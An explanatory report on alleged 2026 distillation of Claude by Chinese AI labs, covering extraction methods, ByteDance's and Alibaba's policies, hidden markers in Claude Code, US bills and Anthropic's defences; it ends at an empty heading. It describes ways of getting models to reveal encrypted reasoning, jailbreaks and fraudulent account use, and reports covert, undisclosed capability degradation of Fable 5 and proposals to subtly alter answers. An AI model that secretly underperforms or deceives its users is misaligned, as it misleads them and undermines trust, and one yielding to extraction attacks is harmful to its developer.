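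CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Other assessments rated it higher. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the cost. Zhipu estimated that the model was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding.

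Kimi K3 followed in July. In Moonshot's tests, it beat Opus 4.8 on every coding benchmark and on PostTrain Bench, where a model trains another model, similar to what SenseTime allegedly wanted from Claude. Moonshot published K3's parameters, so any of the four labs with enough hardware can run it. A lab that was satisfied with Opus 4.8 in June could probably have switched to K3 for most of these jobs by August. K3 would still fall short of the stronger models that American labs have released since.

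How much that shortfall matters depends on the job. Cleaning and reformatting text require reliability more than intelligence, so GLM-5.2 or K3 should do them about as well as Claude, except when the job involves recovering hidden reasoning. A weaker model can also work for filtering. Suppose 70% of a lab's candidate examples are good. A strong grader that accepts 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones leaves a data set in which 4.3% of the examples are bad. A weaker grader that accepts 90% and 20% leaves 8.7%. But if the lab runs the weaker grader twice and keeps only what passes both times, the share of bad examples falls to 2.1%, assuming the errors are independent. The lab throws away more good examples, but this hardly matters when examples are easy to produce. In practice a grader tends to repeat its mistakes, so using two different models would work better than running one model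 twice.

Writing tasks with tests is almost as easy to move to another model, because running the code catches many of the errors. Grading is riskier when the grades serve as rewards, because the model being trained can exploit a grader's blind spot, and adding a second grader helps little if it has the same one. Claude was probably hardest to replace for rebuilding environments and looking after training runs, which are long tasks where small mistakes accumulate.

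A lab short of chips might prefer Claude even for a job its own model could do well, because Claude runs on chips that Anthropic pays for, in data centres that American export controls don't affect. If Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude averaged 5,000 tokens of output, they came to 17 billion tokens. At the usual reseller price, about 14% of list, that much output from Opus 4.8 would cost around $60,000. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. Running GLM-5.2 on the same work would have tied up processors that Zhipu needed for training and for its own customers. A lab that lost Claude for such jobs could still do them, but would have to use its own computing time.

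The timing also makes it unlikely that June's exchanges contributed much to GLM-5.2. If Anthropic's 17 days were consecutive and ran into July, they began no earlier than 15 June, and GLM-5.2 was out by the 24th. A later model such as GLM-5.3 is more likely to have benefited. Zhipu may also have distilled Claude before June, in which case the Chinese substitute for Claude would have been developed partly from Claude's outputs.

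### The replies

The Chinese government responded on behalf of the industry. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, but offered "constructive and professional discussions".

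The ministry was answering the agencies on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, so it can't have been responding to the claims about Xiaomi's customers, SenseTime's data vendors or MiniMax's shell company. The version of the Reuters story on Anthropic's findings carried by the Indian news site ThePrint includes no reply from any of the accused labs. The comparison with American companies is partly fair, but those companies could download the Chinese models openly.

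An Bo, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, made a more precise objection in the Global Times article *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责* (冯, 2026). The agencies had called distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". An left open whether the companies had used American models' outputs, but said the public evidence doesn't fit the word "core". It shows companies with few chips reaching high performance through better architectures and lower-precision arithmetic, much of which outsiders can verify.

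The details about Zhipu and Xiaomi mostly support him on this point. A lab needs practice environments and graders only if it runs its own reinforcement learning, and copying can hardly be the core of a process in which the model learns from its own attempts. But the details are less reassuring about the labs' independence. If Anthropic is right, Zhipu used Claude at nearly every step of post-training, a kind of reliance that people arguing about distillation tend to overlook.

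### The customers' data

Many Chinese readers saw Anthropic's report as a privacy story. The Chinese business magazine Caixin headlined its article *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), or "Anthropic says Chinese large models leaked Chinese users' data to its models for 'distillation' training". The article names DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot.

Xiaomi also had non-Chinese customers. Anthropic says many of the sessions came through routing services, which let programmers switch between different companies' models and are popular in the United States and Europe. The requests contained names, contact details, company data and other sensitive material from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic found no indication that this material included data on Americans.

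A programmer in Lyon, for example, might have chosen MiMo through such a service and pasted in a customer list to test a script. The list would have gone to the routing service and then to Xiaomi, as the programmer might have expected. If Xiaomi replayed the session, the list would also have gone to a reseller and to Anthropic, whose investigators described such material and so could evidently read it. The reseller is the worst of these destinations because it may keep the session and sell it, and another lab could then buy it as part of a data set. Closing the account with Xiaomi would not delete any of those copies or remove what a model had already memorised.

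Anthropic considers this probably inconsistent with privacy law and with the labs' own terms. In its privacy policy for MiMo's desktop version, Xiaomi tells users that it collects what they put in, including files, to provide the conversation service. Users who read that would have little reason to expect their data to be replayed through a competitor's model. The policy for Xiaomi's programming platform took effect on 25 June 2026, about two months after the alleged replays, so it can't show what users had agreed to in March. Where EU law applies, a company has to tell people who will receive their data, or at least what kind of recipient will.

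The Chinese commentary account 野生编辑部 (2026), in *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's AI models are politically foolish"), objects that Anthropic uses the phrase "distillation attack" for three separate things: breaking a supplier's terms, opening accounts by fraud, and secretly forwarding users' requests. The distinction is useful because each harms different people. Anthropic can complain about the first, and the owners of stolen cards about the second. Only the third harms the labs' own customers, and it would do so even if Anthropic didn't object to distillation.

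野生编辑部 thinks a blanket ban on distillation would deny Chinese labs a way to catch up. It suggests a narrower practice in which labs prepare question banks in advance, collect data offline with identifying details removed, and keep the work completely separate from real users' data. Xiaomi allegedly did something close to this when it had Claude write both sides of a conversation, which exposes no real customer's information but would still have broken Anthropic's terms. 野生编辑部 expects government and corporate customers to start asking for proof that the whole training process is clean, which a lab will struggle to provide if it has passed their sessions to a reseller.

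## Companies that banned the practice or the tool: ByteDance and Alibaba

If Chinese labs owe much of their progress to American models' answers, a lab that refuses to train on those answers should fall behind. ByteDance is a rough test of this. Anthropic did not name it in February 2026 or in September, and it is not among the six companies in the US agencies' warning. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told researchers in July that they could accept being behind for a while but must not distil rivals' models. That same month, Alibaba banned Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a possible test of how much Chinese engineers depend on American agents for daily work.

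### ByteDance's rule

The fullest account comes from the Chinese technology outlet Guixinren, which Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises in English. In 2023 some ByteDance engineers used text from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a smaller model. That April the company began checking how staff used GPT, and its model team told them to keep GPT's output out of training data. ByteDance later compared its models' answers with GPT's, partly to find out whether its data labellers had secretly used GPT to do their work. Researchers could still distil ByteDance's own models.

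Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, argued about the rule at least three more times.

| Date | What prompted the debate | What some researchers proposed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Adding answers from closed American models to improve reasoning |
| Around the end of 2025 | American labs' new Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Chinese labs could not buy | Using rivals' outputs to make up for the missing computing power |
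| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Distilling only open-weight models |

Management refused each time. 胡喆 (2026) points out in *反蒸馏* ("Against distillation") that the account of the three debates comes from a single outlet. Zhang's speech is better sourced, because The Information cited two employees who were there and The Paper, a state-backed Chinese outlet, had its own sources inside the company.

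The scope of the rule is less certain. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) notes that The Information did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. According to Guixinren, Seed adopted an explicit policy against distilling open-weight models only after the July meeting, along with technical checks to trace suspected cases. ByteDance's reported 2023 rule was narrower and concerned GPT.

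The Information's sources said ByteDance was partly trying to protect TikTok from more trouble in Washington. Guixinren's sources gave TikTok "almost zero" weight, and ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that talk of outside pressure was guesswork. 胡喆 adds that a company worried only about Washington would have no reason to ban training on K3, which anyone can download and run without a fake account. But the White House had just accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build K3, so a company that trained on K3's answers could have been accused of acquiring Claude's abilities second-hand.

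### OpenAI's models in the first Seed project

In December 2023 The Verge reported on leaked ByteDance documents about Project Seed, the company's effort to build a language model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*, the documents showed that ByteDance used OpenAI's models at nearly every stage, including training and evaluation. Employees discussed hiding the evidence through "data desensitization". OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, and 胡喆 writes that OpenAI never published a conclusion.

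Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) reports that ByteDance denied breaking OpenAI's terms and pointed to the safeguards it had introduced that April. A spokesperson acknowledged that ByteDance had used GPT-generated text to annotate data early in the project, but said the company had removed it from the training data around mid-2023. This timing is compatible with an April rule, but suggests that staff took some months to comply.

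OpenAI also called ByteDance's use of its API "minimal" in a statement quoted in The Star's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance* (2023), whereas The Verge said that ByteDance often reached its usage limits. Both could be right, because The Verge's report concerned access through Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft may have handled most of the traffic, with little of it appearing in OpenAI's own records.

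Text from a 2023 GPT model would be of little use to a lab in 2026, so the old episode hardly affects a comparison of current models. ByteDance's present access to American models matters more. It is one of Microsoft's biggest AI customers and can send requests to OpenAI's models without Anthropic seeing them. Anthropic's silence about ByteDance is therefore good evidence only about Claude. The US agencies' silence about ByteDance is somewhat more reassuring, since they listed GPT models among those that other Chinese labs allegedly distilled.

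ByteDance's ban on distillation still leaves room for other uses of American models. The Financial Times reported that the company reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions. If that is correct, ByteDance was paying for Claude as a coding assistant while prohibiting the use of its outputs to train ByteDance's own models.

### How far behind ByteDance is

ByteDance employees told The Information that the company's language models trailed those of other Chinese labs partly because it was reluctant to distil, according to DoNews (2026). Liang conceded on 6 August that the gap with the leading foreign models had widened somewhat.

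Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, gives some idea of where the accused labs stood. In the week to 2 August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came fifth on its general list and Kimi K3 came 13th. IT Home's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings summary, also mentions an older Qwen model among the Chinese entries in the top 25, but no language model from ByteDance. That absence is weak evidence that ByteDance's models are worse, because the company may not regularly enter its best ones. Pekingnology says they have had little visibility on international leaderboards.

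ByteDance's own claims suggest a smaller gap. It released Seed 2.1 on 23 June and presented it as level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three areas, according to *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* ("ByteDance officially releases Doubao Seed 2.1") (杨, 2026). It also claimed the top score on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. That same month, Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, placed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5. By these measures, ByteDance was about level with Zhipu, one of the accused labs, just before K3 and Qwen3.8-Max came out, although no outside rating supports the Seed 2.1 claim here.

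### Why one company is a weak control

In a good experiment, ByteDance and Moonshot would differ only in distillation. But ByteDance also has far more money, staff and computing power, which should put it ahead. A reader might conclude that distillation must be powerful if a much smaller company can overtake it.

ByteDance has disadvantages too. A former engineer there says in index.vn's *Former ByteDance engineer says China's AI industry remains far behind the US* that Google can complete a full round of training in three months, while ByteDance probably needs six. The engineer also complains of poor data and infrastructure. According to an April 2026 headline in DoNews' *字节Seed*, more than 70 people left Seed in about a year, and 30 of them joined Tencent.

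Suppose that ByteDance's model scores five points below Moonshot's on some test, even though ByteDance's greater resources should add ten points. If slow training and staff losses lowered its score by eight points, the ban accounts for the remaining seven. If they lowered it by 15, the ban had no effect. Nobody outside the company can know which case is true, and comparing it with a second lab that abstained would help only if that lab had different strengths and weaknesses.

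The comparison is also difficult because Seed's reasoning models were behind R1 before the ban. That lag led Seed's researchers to propose distillation in January 2025, and the ban may have affected it afterward. Outsiders also do not know whether DeepSeek used distillation to build R1, so Seed may have been behind a lab that trained its model mostly by its own methods.

ByteDance could run a much better test by training one copy of a Seed model on K3's answers and another on its own data, but its policy presumably forbids this.

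Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive at Seed, concedes that distillation would be the easiest way to launch a strong model within a few months. In Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*, Zhu gives two reasons against it. The more important one is that distilled data hides whether pre-training has worked. For example, two base models might score 40 and 50 after ByteDance's ordinary fine-tuning. If training on trillions of tokens of a rival's excellent answers raises both to 70, the researchers can no longer tell which base was better, and may build the next model on the wrong one. A lab can avoid part of this problem by testing each base model before adding the distilled data.

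The American accusations also imply much less than trillions of tokens. Even at 5,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would total about 755 billion. Zhu's concern applies less to a lab that uses a few billion tokens to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

The other reason is that future models may reason more in internal numbers and less in words, leaving rivals less to copy. If Zhu is right about either point, ByteDance's refusal could help its later models, and a comparison made in 2026 would overstate the disadvantage. Seed's management admits that the strategy could instead leave Seed far behind.

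### Hidden markers in Claude Code

Anthropic has never offered Claude Code in China, but programmers there use it. In July 2026, Reuters described it as popular among them. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) says that Chinese developers routinely find ways around Anthropic's restrictions. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* found engineers who preferred Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to domestic tools. None of these sources estimates how many people use it.

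At the end of June a Reddit user revealed that Claude Code had been secretly marking requests from China. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the feature dated from version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. When a user was using a proxy, the software checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, whether requests went through a Chinese web address, and whether the user had a connection to a Chinese AI lab. It then recorded the results by making tiny changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model.

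The altered prompt still looked like ordinary English. According to the security company Malwarebytes, only someone who inspected the underlying character codes would notice the change. For example, two apostrophes can look the same on a screen but have different codes, so software can signal yes or no by choosing between them.

The markers addressed a weakness in Anthropic's other checks. When a programmer in Hangzhou buys access through a reseller in Singapore, Anthropic sees a Singaporean account and internet address. But Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer, so a marker added there is still in the request when the reseller forwards it to Anthropic. If hundreds of requests from one account carried the marker, Anthropic could reasonably suspect a reseller.

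An Anthropic employee described the feature on X as "an experiment we launched in March" to stop abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. The code had been in the product for ten weeks by the time of the US order of 12 June restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, although Malwarebytes suggests that the order may have triggered the feature. Anthropic removed the markers. As of early July, it had not published a detailed account of them.

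The markers were probably better at catching ordinary programmers than organised distillation. A lab could change its computers' time zone to Singapore's, which shows the same time as Shanghai's, or send requests from its own software instead of Claude Code. The markers also indicated a user's location but not their purpose. They may still have helped Anthropic link accounts to Alibaba, since the traffic described in its June letter began 20 days after the markers appeared. Anthropic has not said whether they did.

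### The ban and the ministry's alert

On 2 July Alibaba told staff that it had added Claude Code to its list of high-risk software and would ban its use in the office from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes the notice, which had been seen by the South China Morning Post, a newspaper Alibaba owns. A person familiar with the order told Reuters that employees were to use Qoder, Alibaba's own coding platform (AsiaOne, *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*, 2026).

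Security was a sensible reason for the ban, because Claude Code can read a company's source code and run commands, and it had just been found to contain an undisclosed function. Alibaba had other motives too. Anthropic had accused it of distillation three weeks earlier, so Alibaba did not want to send requests to Anthropic that were marked as coming from Alibaba's offices. The ban also gave Qoder thousands of new users.

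China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry oversees, publicly warned on 8 July that Claude Code contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying information to Anthropic without their consent. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, according to The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). The complaint about consent was fair, but "backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer, and the known markers only sent information out.

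Anthropic replied that it had never authorised users in China (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*). That explains why Anthropic wanted to find these users, but not why it didn't tell everyone else who installed the software about the method.

*China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that the database told organisations to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the markers. A Chinese company could follow that advice and keep using Claude Code. If the ministry had wanted to end Chinese use of the tool, it could have left out the option to upgrade. Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer in Beijing, still expected more companies to give up foreign AI tools because of security worries and the national push for self-reliance.

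### Qoder, Trae and the models inside them

A company can change the model in a coding agent without changing the software around it. ByteDance did this when Trae dropped Claude and offered GPT-5 and other models instead, so an engineer who switches from Claude Code to a Chinese tool may still be using an American model. In July 2026 DeepSeek adapted its V4-Flash model to work in OpenAI's Codex (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). Some of DeepSeek's customers were already using its models through Claude Code, so engineers who keep Claude Code may be using another company's model in it.

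By mid-2026, the gap between Claude and the leading Chinese models was small, at least for building web pages. On Arena's front-end list for the week to 2 August, Claude Opus 5 led with 1705 points, Kimi K3 was second with 1676 and Qwen3.8-Max was fourth with 1668. On the usual Elo scale, voters would prefer Opus 5's page to Qwen's about 55% of the time.

An attractive page built from a short request is much easier to judge than a repair to a large, old code base, where an agent must work for hours without breaking anything else. The rankings also predate Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and they compare models, not complete products such as Qoder or Trae. The engineers who, according to WIRED, preferred Claude Code and Codex may have done so because the models were better, because the software around them was better, or out of habits formed when the gap was wider.

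The ban probably hurt Alibaba most on long tasks and least on routine programming, where Qwen was already good. It also began before Qwen3.8-Max appeared on Arena's list, so engineers may have had a worse substitute in the first weeks than in August. The reports on the ban give no figures for engineers' output before or after it. Alibaba could measure the effect from its own records, for instance by comparing how long teams that had relied on Claude Code took to close bug reports in June and in August.

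### Alibaba's traffic after 10 July

Anthropic's count of Alibaba's traffic runs through the end of July, three weeks into the ban. If the count in its June letter was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. Even at the reported peak of nearly 3 million a day, the 34 days before the ban, from 6 June to 9 July, would account for only about 102 million. That leaves at least 20 million exchanges after the ban began.

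But if the letter's count was too low, all 151 million exchanges could have occurred before 10 July, at an average of 2.2 million a day.

Traffic could have stayed heavy after that date even if engineers obeyed the order. Alibaba banned Claude Code in the office, but a program that collects training data can send requests to Claude without it. Engineers could also have kept using the tool at home, where the markers would no longer reveal them once they had updated it. Daily totals would help distinguish these explanations. A sharp fall on 10 July would suggest that much of the traffic Anthropic had counted came from Alibaba's staff writing software, while steady traffic would suggest automated collection or engineers who had found another way to use Claude.

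## The US clampdown of 2026 and its reported effects

Until April 2026, the US government mostly left American AI companies to deal with distillation themselves. Over the next five months, the White House, Congress and three security agencies took up the issue, while the companies made their models' reasoning harder to extract. The first reports of resulting delays at Chinese labs came in November, just as the US government also restricted the computing power those labs rent abroad.

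### The April memo

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who three months later would accuse Moonshot of distilling Fable, sent a memo to the heads of federal agencies. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and extracted the models' capabilities with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

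Kratsios promised that the administration would tell American companies who was distilling their models and how, make it easier for them to coordinate, and work with them on best practices. It would also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web (2026) notes that the memo was a non-binding policy statement and came with no sanctions. Lawfare doubted that the memo would have Chinese labs "shaking in their boots". The quickest result was diplomatic. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions, cites reports that the State Department told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

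Kratsios also argued that companies relying on distillation build on "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in their models. This may be true of a lab's next model, which could suffer if the lab can no longer get answers from the teacher model, but it is less convincing for the current model because the lab can test it directly.

### What the bills would do

Congress has considered stronger measures. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* a week before the memo. In August, Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced a similar bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act.

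Both bills would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign actors had distilled closed American models without authorisation and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The government would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The bills differ mainly in what happens after that.

| | House bill (H.R. 8283) | Senate bill (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 15 April 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
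| Committee | Foreign Affairs, which approved it on 22 April | Banking |
| Entity List | Officials vote on whether to add each company | Commerce Department must add every company it identifies |
| Freezing of property | President may order it | President must order it |
| Way out | Officials can decline to act | President can waive either penalty, with a written explanation to Congress |

American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Freezing a company's property goes further, because it also bans transactions in anything the company owns in the United States or that Americans hold for it.

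*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, describes the bill as authorising these penalties, but the bill's text uses "shall", which makes them mandatory. Just Security argued that Washington's leverage under the House bill comes from discretion, because a president can offer to withhold penalties if a lab gives up its fake accounts. Under the Senate bill, a president could still bargain by offering a waiver, but would have to justify each one to Congress.

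The Senate's definition of a "model extraction attack" covers any unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model, if the extractor evades access controls, uses fraudulent credentials or breaks terms that forbid such use. The extraction doesn't have to be large-scale or secret, so the definition covers more than Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation. The penalties could apply to a French start-up but not to an American one. It's unclear whether SenseTime's alleged use of Claude to monitor training runs would count, since that helps to develop a model without obviously extracting anything.

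Officials could infer a lab's purpose from the volume and pattern of its requests, coordinated accounts, and the timing of its next model, but these kinds of evidence proved ambiguous in Alibaba's case.

An Entity List entry wouldn't directly stop distillation, because labs can bypass export licensing by opening accounts under false names. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military, and Anthropic says Zhipu was distilling Claude in June 2026. A property freeze would hurt more, because it would affect payments, cloud contracts and licensing. It would also hurt some American companies. Just Security warns that cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and that businesses that build products on Chinese open-weight models would face hard legal questions.

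As of mid-October, the Commerce Department had listed no company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the department to list companies and Congress to pass the House bill. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November also recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction, which suggests that the government had yet to impose many.

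Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Just Security had expected that the House bill might pass as part of the annual defence bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compared the full House's version of the defence bill with a Senate committee's, so the chambers still had to agree on a text. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the House bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

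Other proposals are milder or have a different target. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance for companies. Zhou describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would ban the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, or models "substantially derived" from theirs by distillation or other means. The ban could also affect American developers such as Cursor, which would have to show that its Composer 2 agent was not substantially derived from Kimi.

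### The "critical core"

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Kratsios had. They concluded from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the six companies' campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development, "not a supplement" to it. They also wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

Most of the evidence the agencies publish is about methods. The companies allegedly reached American models through the suppliers' own interfaces, cloud providers, routing services and transfer stations. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a supplier blocked one route, their software switched to another, and they ran quality checks to detect whether a supplier was tampering with the answers. The agencies also list the models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others allegedly distilled, though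 some dates in those lists are impossible.

The agencies give very few figures. They say the six companies together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since late 2024, and that this made development significantly faster and cheaper. They don't say how many months or dollars this saved, and they publish no logs or test scores.

Even the agencies' total, given as "millions" and "billions", is surprisingly vague. Anthropic's September counts for Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu add up to about 190 million exchanges, mostly in three months. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that would be 190 billion tokens from Claude alone. The agencies' wording is compatible with those numbers, but since they were arguing from scale, they would probably have published the larger figures if they had them and trusted them.

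The amount of distilled data also doesn't show whether distillation was the core of a model's development. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, but they could still be important, since the s1 experiment produced a large gain in mathematics from 1,000 examples. The agencies would need to show how much worse the companies' models would have been without the American answers. Just Security, which wanted sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The advisory did little to change that. The BLADE Act would require a study of the economic and security consequences of distillation, but it doesn't explicitly require an estimate of how much distillation contributed to any model.

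A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

For the same story, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750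 examples.

These papers are better evidence than anything in the advisory in that outsiders can read them. They show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, trained models on the outputs of American models and disclosed it. But academics in the United States do similar work, and none of the projects that Reuters describes produced a flagship model.

Reuters also found documents in which the Chinese government encourages distillation, including a January policy package on AI in manufacturing, but none in which it tells companies to distil American models. Officials may have known about the campaigns, but this encouragement doesn't show that they did.

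### How the companies defend their models

The agencies advised American companies to watch for subscribers who use far more than their plans suggest, and for new accounts that immediately run at maximum capacity. They also recommended comparing records across model suppliers, cloud platforms and routing services, because the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests among these services.

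The companies were already doing some of this, and their most specific new defence protects the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how it works. When Claude works on a task over several exchanges, it needs its reasoning from the earlier ones. Anthropic sends that reasoning to the customer's software in an encrypted block that Claude can read but the customer can't, and the software returns the block with the next request. But a customer could get Claude to print the block's contents by rewriting the earlier part of the conversation.

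Anthropic's servers now check that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails or Claude continues without the block. The check applies to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. With Opus 5.5 and some other models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. On several models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can now use it, so a lab whose account Anthropic has banned can't simply move its saved blocks to another account.

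This should help against turning encrypted reasoning back into text, the method Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek and Moonshot. It helps less against Alibaba's alleged method, a fixed prompt that made Claude reason in the visible answer, which Anthropic has to catch by analysing requests. The commands and file edits in coding sessions also remain visible.

Zhou reports that in October Anthropic introduced a two-stage detector for bulk extraction. Anthropic reduces suspected distillers' quotas, then bans them, and charges for some malicious requests even if they return nothing useful. The company says its measures cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90% to 99%.

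Nobody outside Anthropic can check that figure, and it measures text, not the effect on rival models. Anthropic says Zhipu's cleaning system handled about 770,000 exchanges in ten days. If each yielded one trace, a 90% cut would leave 77,000 traces and a 99% cut would leave 7,700. Even 7,700 is more than seven times the number s1 used, though an experienced lab would probably gain less from them.

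Anthropic asked other American suppliers to adopt similar defences, since distillers will otherwise move to whichever supplier is least protected. Sharing information would also help, because requests from several Chinese labs passed through some of the same accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security, they were sharing little about distillation in April because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to share. Just Security recommends that the government reassure them, as it did in 2014 for information about cyber attacks.

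Identity checks, such as those Anthropic began in April, make each false account more expensive, but resellers have already adapted to them.

### The cost to honest users

Many developers' software edits earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as to shorten a long session and save money, insert a reminder or add a tool halfway through a task. Anthropic concedes that some of this software needs rewriting, and that Claude can produce significantly more tokens, which the developer pays for, if it continues without its earlier reasoning. Claude Code users don't have to change anything.

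Detection affects fewer people, but more severely. Zhou reports that Anthropic puts its detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Suppose this rate refers to accounts, and 1,000 out of a million accounts are distilling. A detector that catches 90% of distillers and flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers, so slightly more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Anthropic can reduce the harm by starting with lower quotas and checking further before banning an account.

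In June Anthropic had tried something more drastic. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the document released with Fable 5, in which Anthropic said it had limited the model's effectiveness at frontier AI development, such as building systems for pre-training or designing AI chips. The limits were meant to prevent research assistance rather than distillation, and Anthropic designed them so that users wouldn't know when they were active. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers called this "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic backed down the day after the release.

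Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also quotes, was that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, whereas invisible ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic apologised and called the choice "the wrong tradeoff". The secrecy did have a purpose, because an engineer at a rival lab who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or switch to another model, but one who gets worse code without being told may waste weeks on it. A university researcher who triggered the limit by accident could waste the same time and might conclude that a good idea had failed.

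Visible limits are also sometimes applied by mistake, but users can respond to them. In a discussion of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), one programmer says Fable refused to help with a bug-finding tool, then built it in a second conversation.

Three months after Anthropic's apology, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. This revives the problem in a harder form, because the alterations have to get past Chinese labs that, the agencies say, check answers for tampering. An honest customer suspected by mistake would be even less likely to notice them.

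### China's reply

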